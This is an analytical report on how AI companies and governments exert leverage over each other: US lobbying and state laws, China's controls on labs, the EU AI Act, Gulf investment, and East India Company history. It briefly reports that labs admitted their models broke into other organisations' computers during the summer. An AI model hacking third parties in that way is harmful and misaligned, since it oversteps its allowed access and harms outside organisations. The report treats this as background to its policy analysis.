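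Helping a candidate win does not guarantee the candidate's loyalty either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. A Public First committee spent over $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, in her primary, and she now promises to regulate chatbots. But she may have wanted to do so already, which would explain why Public First chose her.

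The money could have a larger effect on politicians who never receive any. A legislator who watched a committee spend $8 million against Bores might decide to write a housing bill instead of an AI bill, and nobody would see the bill he dropped. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser quoted by NDTV Profit, thinks members of Congress now fear voters more than the committees. The two pressures may affect different politicians, since the committees follow state bills on AI testing and most voters don't.

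Other companies have also formed political committees. Meta launched its own, partly to counter state AI rules, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). In August, Nvidia dropped a longstanding ban on political contributions and registered its first political action committee, the newsletter AI Central reported.

### Whether states may write rules at all

Much of the industry wants Congress to preempt state AI laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued at a debate on 1 December that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty different rulebooks. He gave the example of states that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The complaint is fair, but CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government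 $600 billion by 2035 is much less convincing. About $561 billion of that would be tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

The industry has not got its way in Congress. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones (Mondaq, *President Trump Issues Executive Order*). In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that some state AI rules conflict with federal law. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state laws (Broadband Breakfast,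 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Pressure can work without that authority. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court had ruled. Pressure failed in Connecticut, where the governor signed a broad AI law despite CCIA's request for a veto.

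Utah's bill may return. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, said at the December debate that he would introduce it again. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that he won nearly 70 per cent of the vote in a June primary against a sitting state senator.

Proposals in Congress have become less favorable to the firms. A June draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which applies to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. It would bar states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing that bar with a "floor", a national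 minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place. Companies could then still face different rules in every state.

### California, New York and Illinois

A firm can lose an argument over one bill and still benefit from it, as California shows. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes and let the state sue those that did not. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

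A year later he signed a milder bill, also by Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI had asked California to treat firms that followed certain federal or European arrangements as already compliant, and the law allows a limited version of that for incident reports. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace.

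New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology trade groups and investors objected. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would drop the ban, bring the text close to California's and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result while calling for a national standard. Six months later, the network that OpenAI's president had helped fund defeated the law's author, which makes it hard to tell what OpenAI thought of the law.

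Illinois went further than either state by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. In October, California added laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. These states are beginning to require some of what the White House accord left voluntary, so the firms may soon face heavier obligations than they agreed to with the federal government.

The California and New York bills, though, lost the provisions that would have burdened the firms most and kept the duties to publish information. One would expect this pattern if the firms had shaped the laws, but also if the two governors feared losing investment or sincerely thought strict rules were premature.

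### Why capture is hard to prove

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for claims that an industry has captured a regulator. The accuser should show what policy would have served the public, that the actual policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry's efforts caused the move. New York's fines did move in the industry's direction, but a critic would still have to show that larger fines would have served New Yorkers better and that the governor would have kept them if nobody had lobbied her.

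A firm may also support a rule because it is a good rule, which makes its motives harder to judge. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because the legal shops had to close. A legislator who voted for such a law could have been listening to either group. With AI regulation, the same company, and sometimes the same person, may have both moral and commercial reasons to support a rule. More than 100 firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter in August calling for collective action against AI-enabled cyberattacks. Several of them also sell tools for defending against such attacks, as AI Central points out, but the danger could still be real.

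A rule can also help a firm by burdening smaller rivals, and Sacks says Amodei's plans would do this. The charge is weaker against laws that exempt small developers, because they mostly burden Anthropic and its largest competitors. Utah's bill put its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year, and the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold exempts anyone who is not training an enormous model.

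A firm may also back a mild rule to avoid a harsher one. After SB 1047, every lab in California knew that the legislature was willing to pass something stricter than SB 53, so a lab's endorsement of SB 53 shows only that it preferred the bill to the alternative it expected.

Better evidence comes from cases where self-interest and principle would lead a firm to take different positions. If Anthropic supported a rule that would cost it more than it would cost OpenAI, or kept supporting audits after failing one, self-interest would be a poor explanation. Internal emails would be even better evidence of a firm's motives.

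### Asking to be slowed down

In September Amodei published an essay calling on the leading firms to coordinate the pace of AI development and to let outside evaluators work inside their labs. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, according to the news agency ANI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* notes that employees joined executives in asking the government to intervene. Trump resisted, arguing that AI is vital to American interests. An AP-NORC poll cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* found that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

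A company could have several motives for the request at once. It could be sincere, because the labs had spent the summer admitting that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. It could also want to protect its business, since a slowdown by everybody would let the leaders keep their lead and save money on training. And firms that expect a crackdown after the next accident may prefer a slowdown they have helped to design.

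The timing makes pure cynicism less likely in Anthropic's case. It was about to sell shares to the public, and its enormous computing contracts make sense only if it grows quickly. Telling investors that the industry should slow down was unlikely to raise the share price. But American companies have to disclose serious risks when they sell shares, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reports. Since Anthropic had to publish such a warning anyway, it had less to lose by repeating it in an essay. Amodei could also reasonably have guessed that Trump would say no, in which case asking carried little risk.

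OpenAI's motives are just as hard to judge. Altman said the company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But it was also seeking private money, which would reduce its need for a share sale if it raised enough.

OpenAI's staff provide somewhat better evidence, because some of them acted against the company's leadership. Brockman had already given $25 million to Leading the Future and planned to give another $25 million. After the Bores race, employees objected so strongly that he cancelled the second donation. Most of them presumably own shares in OpenAI, so light regulation might have made them richer.

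The labs can't easily slow down by themselves, because a lab that waits alone loses customers and a private agreement to wait together could break competition law. A government order would solve both problems. Unusually, companies asked for such an order, and the government refused. Unless the firms were bluffing, they failed to get the rule they wanted from a president who was otherwise very friendly to the industry.

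### What the new Congress and the FTC could change

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which means at least 11 Republican senators and, if everyone votes, up to 31 Republicans in the House. Groups that oppose a law therefore need far fewer allies in Congress than groups that want one. A spokesman for Leading the Future has already reminded reporters of the 60-vote threshold.

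Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would require more incident reports, as well as audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law, will be in the House to argue for it. But if Obernolte leaves, the bill loses its Republican sponsor when it needs Republican votes in the Senate. Some Democrats are also competing with each other, since incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel that would take over part of their work.

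The new Democratic majority can investigate AI companies without the support of Trump or the Republicans. Its committees can subpoena documents and question executives under oath, and Democrats have promised to look into the companies' safety disclosures and ties to the White House.

In mid-October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It also intends to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry extends to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Scrutiny of METR could expose weak testing, or it could make independent evaluators more nervous about working with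 the labs.

The FTC can't create a licensing system for AI. But companies it accuses of unfair or deceptive practices often settle, and its data security settlements commonly last 20 years and require regular outside assessments. A settlement with OpenAI could turn something like the accord's voluntary audit into an enforceable duty, with fines for violations. Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they direct in security tests hack a third party. He also sits on a task force that reports to the president, and his agency is trying to weaken state AI laws. The inquiry's outcome may therefore depend heavily on what Trump wants from the firms when it ends.

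State officials can act on their own. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, and Democrats won five more attorney general offices in November.

The FTC's demands cover what the firms told their customers, so they may reveal little about what the firms told legislators. A congressional committee could ask for those communications, along with the emails in which a company decided to endorse one bill and oppose another.

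## How the balance differs in China, Europe and the Gulf

A company headquartered in San Francisco has to answer an American subpoena. Governments elsewhere can usually reach only its local office and sales, so they need other leverage. China has frontier firms of its own, and its courts rarely stop officials from punishing them. The European Union has about 450 million consumers but few frontier firms. The Gulf monarchies have capital, energy and land for data centres.

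China is the best test of whether a stronger state gets more out of its AI firms. Segal writes that the Communist Party is "in command" there, and he counts its stable relationship with the firms as an advantage over the United States. But the party's control has also hurt China, and some of the damage came before ChatGPT appeared.

### How Beijing controls a private company

Chinese law requires companies to let Communist Party members on their staff form a Party organisation, and the Party's own rules call for one wherever at least three members work. In a private firm, this organisation does not formally run the business, but through it executives learn early what the Party wants and officials learn what the executives are planning.

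The Chinese state also buys very small shareholdings that carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. By contrast, the American government got no board seat with its 9.9 per cent stake in Intel.

In China, licensing lets officials block a product before it reaches the public. Since August 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots with the internet regulator, and many have had to pass a security assessment. According to the Cairo Review, the government can also decide who gets scarce computing power and what state-owned companies buy. A lab that displeased officials could therefore lose its permit, its computing power and its largest customers without the government passing any law against it.

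### Ant Group and the price of the crackdown

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks thought like pawnshops and that regulators were stifling innovation. His payments and lending company, Ant Group, was about to raise at least $34 billion in what would have been the largest share offering in history. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing.

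Officials had reasons besides wounded pride, since Ant arranged enormous numbers of small loans but left banks with nearly all the risk. But the government went on to punish much of the industry. It fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), removed the taxi company Didi from app stores days after its New York listing, and banned tutoring companies from making a profit on school subjects. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. That July, Ant offered to buy back shares at a valuation of about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020.

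Press estimates put the fall in the value of China's large technology companies at more than $1 trillion. The crackdown did not cause all of it, since rising interest rates also hit American technology shares in 2022 and Covid lockdowns hurt Chinese sales. Estimates of lost investment are even less certain. The Financial Times reported in 2024, using the database IT Juzi, that founders had started about 51,000 companies in China in 2018 but only about 1,200 in 2023. The true fall was probably smaller, because such databases often don't list new companies until years after they start.

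Deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 per cent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20 per cent in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Wang attributes the fall mainly to tension with Washington, which announced limits on American investment in Chinese AI in August 2023.

The Chinese state has replaced some of that money with national AI funds and hundreds of billions of yuan for AI ventures. Much of it may be wasted, since roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in two years. Wang thinks this may be normal for Chinese industrial policy, because Beijing used state capital in a similar way to build up the solar panel and electric car industries. State funding also gives officials more leverage over founders, because a founder who might once have raised money from Goldman Sachs is now more likely to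 need a fund that answers to officials.

### How China undid an American company's purchase

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or coding with little supervision. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, built the first versions. After the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in 2025, Manus closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore without asking the Chinese government, according to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The move avoided American limits on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad. In December Meta bought the company for more than $2 billion.

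Chinese regulators began investigating within days. In March 2026 they summoned two founders to Beijing for talks and then barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, ordered the parties to cancel the sale. It claimed authority over a deal between companies in Singapore and California because the original Beijing company still existed. Manus had not finished closing that company, according to Mint's *China Bans Meta’s Acquisition of Manus on National Security Grounds*.

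At first it was unclear whether the order could work, since Meta had already built Manus's software into some of its tools. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that it was more of a warning to other startups and a way to gain leverage before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping (The Irish Times, *China blocks Meta’s $2bn purchase of AI group Manus*, 2026). But by June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and warned that some users might lose their data (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

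Beijing could not enforce its decision in California, but two of the founders were within its reach. It also had influence over Chinese advertisers, who supplied about 11 per cent of Meta's revenue in 2024. Neither fact proves why Meta complied, and Meta maintained that the purchase had been legal. China's Foreign Investment Law makes such security decisions final, so Meta could not challenge this one in court as Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's measures in San Francisco, where a judge suspended them within four weeks.

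The case also makes it harder for a Chinese startup to avoid Chinese regulation by moving abroad. Carl Li, a lawyer at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun quoted by Business Standard, wrote that regulators may now look at where a technology came from, where the research happened and the founders' nationality, as well as where the company is registered.

### Engineers who need permission to travel

An American lab's best protection against its government may be that its researchers can quit. China has made quitting harder. In March 2025 officials reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States. By 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people by how important their work is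 to the country, so a junior engineer could need approval even if her manager doesn't.

China tightened the rules again in September with regulations that allow it to ban people who break technology export rules from leaving the country (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

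A travel ban can keep an engineer in Hangzhou, but it can't make her work hard or have good ideas. It may also persuade ambitious students to leave before they become important enough to be banned from travelling. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that China had done very well at bringing talented people home, but that these might now be "one way journeys". The damage would take years to appear, because today's leading researchers are already in China and the policy mainly discourages future ones.

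### The chips in Hong Kong

Beijing also limits which chips its companies may buy. After Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, Chinese officials largely blocked its import. The H200 is not Nvidia's newest chip, but Chinese alternatives could not yet match all its capabilities, especially for training models. Officials worried more about relying on an American supplier than about this gap.

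In July 2026 Chinese authorities partly relaxed their restrictions on importing H200 chips. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while the country kept trying to make its own chips. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences granted case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), most of each company's American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

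The figures below show how little the companies got. They come from Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026) and CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which attribute most of them to unnamed people.

| H200 chips in 2026 | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' requests by July | more than 400,000 | Zafar |
| Approvals that officials discussed in July | fewer than 200,000 | CNA |
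| Received by each of several large internet companies by early November | about 10,000 | CNA |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | about 600,000 | CNA |

By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, roughly three times its price a year earlier. American export controls explain part of the shortage, but the Chinese government was also holding up 600,000 chips in Hong Kong.

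The policy helped Chinese chip makers, which hold 41 per cent of the domestic market for AI chips, the research firm IDC estimates (The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*). It may also look wiser with time, because in late 2026 Washington made it harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. The lab Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot warned that its gap between major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Tencent was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget for 2027 to Chinese suppliers (Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*). A company that had switched earlier would have been less exposed to the new restrictions, but it would have trained its models on worse chips in the meantime, and Chinese factories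 still cannot make enough chips.

### What Chinese firms have gained in return

The small supply of H200s suggests that the companies can get some concessions by being useful to Beijing, which wants leading models that run on Chinese chips. Only a handful of companies can provide them. DeepSeek has worked with Huawei on programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). Engineers have little use for a fast chip they cannot easily program, and much of Nvidia's hold on its customers comes from its software.

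DeepSeek also has its choice of investors. It sought about 50 billion yuan in the autumn of 2026, and investors offered far more. The round reached nearly $16 billion and included some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions (The Information, *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*). The state's money might bring influence over the company, or the state might simply have wanted a share of its success. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had led an earlier round, which kept him in control (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

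Officials also know less about the labs than their powers suggest. On 10 September Anthropic published a report on how seven Chinese labs had misused Claude. The report alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed live customer conversations to Claude and trained their own models on the answers. China's internet regulator then began investigating both companies, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The regulator sent officials to question executives at their offices because it feared that military, police and company secrets had reached the United States (The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*). If the allegation is true, two of the most closely watched companies in China had been sending data to an American competitor, and the regulator seems to have acted only after Anthropic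 published its report.

The Cairo Review describes a "paradox of control" in which Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington but cannot compel a lab to stay at the frontier. It cites a 2025 law promoting private companies and official promises of better pay and more computing power for researchers as signs that Beijing does not think orders are enough. It also finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, while Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. But such evidence would be hard to find in China, and an American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese armed forces.

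The stronger state does get more obedience. China reversed a completed sale abroad, kept its companies from getting chips they wanted and restricted the movements of their staff. These measures all prevent something, and the evidence that China can get a better model from a lab by ordering one is much weaker.

### What the European Union can demand

The European Union's AI Act covers any general-purpose model offered in Europe, wherever its developer is based. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also test it for serious dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American FRONTIER Act.

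These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, require changes and order a company to withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For Anthropic, 3 per cent of the current run rate is about $2 billion. That is far more than any American state could fine it for one violation, but it is only eleven days' revenue, and losing European customers would cost the company more.

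Europe had shown before the act that its market gives it leverage. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service within a month, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training. Italy got what it asked for because the changes were easy to make and OpenAI also wanted access to the rest of the European market.

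A firm can also keep a product out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-capable Llama models there because European rules were too unpredictable. Europeans who wanted those models could then blame their own regulators, much as Uber's passengers once blamed city officials.

The Commission usually moves slowly. In December 2023 it opened a case under the EU's law on online platforms against X, Elon Musk's social network, which now belongs to the same group as xAI. It fined X €120 million two years later. By that standard, four months was too short to judge the new powers over AI models.

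For the first year the Commission relied mainly on a voluntary code of practice, which gives companies an easier way to show that they obey the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Meta still has to obey the act, so the code is backed by a law, unlike the White House accord.

### American pressure and a French champion

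The US government has tried to deter Europe from enforcing its platform law. Within weeks of the fine on X, the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies if the Union continued to treat American companies unfairly. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the law, from entering the country.

This pressure can work even if the AI Act stays the same. An official in Brussels deciding whether to investigate OpenAI has to consider tariffs on German cars and the American soldiers who help defend Europe. The American firms therefore gain leverage from their own government. This fits the view that the firms and the government are merging, more so than most of what happened in Washington in 2026.

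One of the companies on the trade representative's list was Mistral, the French lab that comes closest to a European frontier firm. President Macron has urged people to use its chatbot instead of ChatGPT, and the French armed forces have an agreement to use its models. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML led an investment that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, or about $13.7 billion. Anthropic raised money that month at a valuation of $183 billion, about thirteen times as much.

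Having a national champion can make a government less willing to regulate. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. Mistral had lobbied against such rules with help from its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Supporters of this position said strict rules would leave Europe dependent on American companies. The binding rules survived in a milder form, and in February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, including a €15 million investment. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled. The deal was small, though, and a lab has few non-American options for computing power and customers.

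Europe has leverage through ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. Without those machines, TSMC could not go on expanding and Nvidia would eventually run short of chips. The Dutch government decides which countries may receive them. But cutting off TSMC would ruin ASML's business, and the machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a say as well. Europe could threaten to cut off TSMC in a severe crisis, but it could hardly do so over an AI company's paperwork.

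### Gulf money and American chips

Abu Dhabi's fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, so it can profit whichever of them does best. Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's state fund, put $3 billion into xAI shortly before SpaceX took it over. Stakes like these give the investors access to executives and a share of the gains, but not control of the firms.

The money may still influence what a lab is willing to do. In a July 2025 memo to staff, obtained by Wired, Amodei said that Anthropic would seek Gulf investment even though this would probably enrich "dictators". He argued that it was hard to stay at the frontier without that capital. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money the year before on security grounds. It changed its mind without any threat from a Gulf ruler, because its rivals were already taking the money.

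The Gulf states also want the data centres on their own land. In May 2025 Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Belfield expects the largest training run of 2030 to need that much power. The Emirati AI company G42 is building the campus, and OpenAI is to use part of the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE.

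Advanced American chips cannot be exported to the Gulf without an American licence, and Washington has used this to set conditions. G42 had removed Huawei's equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Under a preliminary agreement reported by Reuters in May 2025, the Emirates could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, but four-fifths would go to American companies operating there. The Emirates also promised to invest in data centres in the United States. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each for G42 and Humain, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

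The theory of the obsolescing bargain predicts that the Gulf states will gain leverage once the data centres are built. They could then raise the price of electricity or ask for a larger share of the computing power. But a data centre ages much faster than a copper mine, because its chips fall behind within a few years. Replacing them requires another American licence, so Washington renews its leverage each time Nvidia releases a better chip.

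The Emirates have also done business with the president's family. In 2025 MGX used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trumps, to make a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The issuer can earn interest on the reserves behind such a currency. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and no public evidence shows that the transaction won the Emirates any chips. But Goddard and Newman's neo-royalism predicts this kind of arrangement. A European government seeking the same chips could not easily offer anything similar.

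### Buying sovereignty from a supplier

"Sovereign AI" loosely means AI that a country controls for itself. Companies now sell it, in the form of "sovereign" data centres, cloud services and language models. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, warn that this lets the sellers decide what the word means. They borrow four older meanings of sovereignty to show what a buyer might want:

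- Control over what crosses the border, as when a government requires its citizens' data to stay in the country.
- Effective authority at home. Indigenous nations in Canada, for example, claim the right to own and control data about their people, even against the federal government.
- Freedom from foreign authority. South Koreans wanted their own language models partly because GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands, which Korea holds and Japan claims, as disputed.
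- Recognition by other states. Singapore and Rwanda led the writing of an AI guide for a group of 108 small countries, which hope to count for more together.

A product can satisfy one of these and fail another. A ministry might, for example, store its files in a national data centre that an American company runs with American chips. The files never leave the country, so the ministry controls what crosses the border. But the company could withdraw its service, or the US government could order it to.

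Critics cited by Yew and colleagues argue that sovereign AI often hides continued dependence on American firms while letting politicians claim independence. They compare the countries that buy it with Middle Eastern states whose oil was controlled by foreign companies in the twentieth century. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came to take a resource and AI companies offer to bring one. But a supplier may still take data and money out of the country and leave little skill behind. They recommend measuring how much technology the buyer receives and tracing where its data goes.

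Most countries could not build the whole system themselves. According to Segal, countries outside the United States and China had a combined share of about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing performance in 2025. He asks whether AI sovereignty is more than a "pipe dream" for middling powers, and thinks they might never catch up if models begin to improve themselves.

That is a good objection to competing with OpenAI, but a country may need much less. A tax office that runs a free, downloadable model on its own computers can keep working whatever the US government does, even if the model is a year out of date. A cyber defence agency facing an attacker with the latest model may need a newer one. Buying a sovereign system makes most sense where an older model will do and a sudden interruption would be very damaging.

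### When Washington cut foreigners off

The June order against Anthropic made this worry real. The firm switched off its two new models for Americans as well, but some Americans got one back first. Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to TechCentral. The same day, OpenAI said it would limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with the government. Altman said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", and OpenAI worried that such a process would keep its tools from international partners.

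Foreign governments had little legal recourse, because the order bound an American company under American law. Their most practical response was to change what they bought. The Cairo Review predicts that the episode will help Chinese open models, which nobody can switch off once a user has downloaded them, and that Beijing will treat the order as proof that American labs are part of the American security establishment.

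This is a forecast, and a cautious buyer has reasons to hesitate: a Chinese model may repeat the Party's views, and no open model was a full substitute for Mythos 5. Contracts would be better evidence than speeches. If foreign ministries began to run important services on open models, or to demand a second supplier, American firms would lose business because of their government's power over them, and would have a commercial reason to resist its next order.

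Countries with no lab, no large fund and a modest market have to rely on ordinary law. Australia questioned OpenAI at a hearing over the breach of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. An Australian parliamentary committee can order people inside the country to give evidence, but it cannot force an executive in San Francisco to appear. Australian courts can fine companies A$50 million or more for the most serious breaches of privacy law, including foreign companies that do business there, but A$50 million would hardly trouble OpenAI. The government could put more pressure on the company if hospitals and ministries refused to buy products whose makers would not answer questions.

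## History: the East India Company, the oil concessions and AT&amp;T

England's government created the East India Company. Rulers in the Middle East granted foreign companies rights to their oil for decades at a time, and the US government let AT&T run most of the country's telephones. Each company became more powerful than the governments had originally intended, and each eventually lost its position to a state. This took 47 years in the case of Saudi oil and 258 years in the case of the East India Company.

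### A company with an army

On 31 December 1600 Elizabeth I gave the East India Company, a group of London merchants, a 15-year monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The grant cost her almost nothing. The merchants took the risk, and the Crown collected customs duties on the pepper they brought home. Later monarchs allowed the company to coin money, build forts and make war on non-Christian rulers. A letter to India took about six months, so London could hardly manage a garrison there itself.

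The company's biggest gain came from its wars in India rather than from London. Its army, under Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whom the company had also defeated, gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. It could then use those taxes to buy Indian cloth, which it had previously paid for with silver from England. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

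Adam Smith argued in 1776 that a company of merchants was perhaps the worst government a country could have. As a ruler, such a company should want its subjects to prosper, but as a trader it wants to buy from them cheaply. Bengal had already suffered from this conflict. When famine killed millions of people there in 1769 and 1770, the East India Company kept collecting taxes and gave very little relief.

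The company had long used money to influence Parliament. James Mill's history of British India records that its spending on gifts to powerful people rose from about £1,200 a year before the revolution of 1688 to nearly £90,000 in 1693. Parliament investigated and sent the company's former governor to the Tower of London. By the late 1760s, by common estimates, about a quarter of MPs owned company stock, and men who had made fortunes in India were buying seats.

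These members did not always protect the company. As shareholders they wanted larger dividends than it could afford, and as politicians they wanted some of Bengal's taxes for the Treasury. In 1767 Parliament made the company pay the government £400,000 a year. The state therefore had a financial interest in the company's conquests before it had done much to supervise them.

Power shifted toward the government when the company ran out of money. In 1772 it was still paying a dividend of 12.5 per cent, but wars had raised its costs, its warehouses were full of unsold tea, and a banking crisis made it hard to borrow. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and attached conditions. The company could pay a dividend of no more than 6 per cent until it had repaid the loan. The Regulating Act named a governor-general and four councillors to govern Bengal, and the directors had to show ministers their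 letters from India about war and politics.

The act worked badly, partly because the councillors could outvote the governor-general. In 1783 Charles James Fox, then a government minister, proposed replacing the directors with commissioners named by Parliament. The company campaigned against his bill, and George III let it be known that he would consider any lord who voted for it an enemy. The Lords rejected it, and the king dismissed the government.

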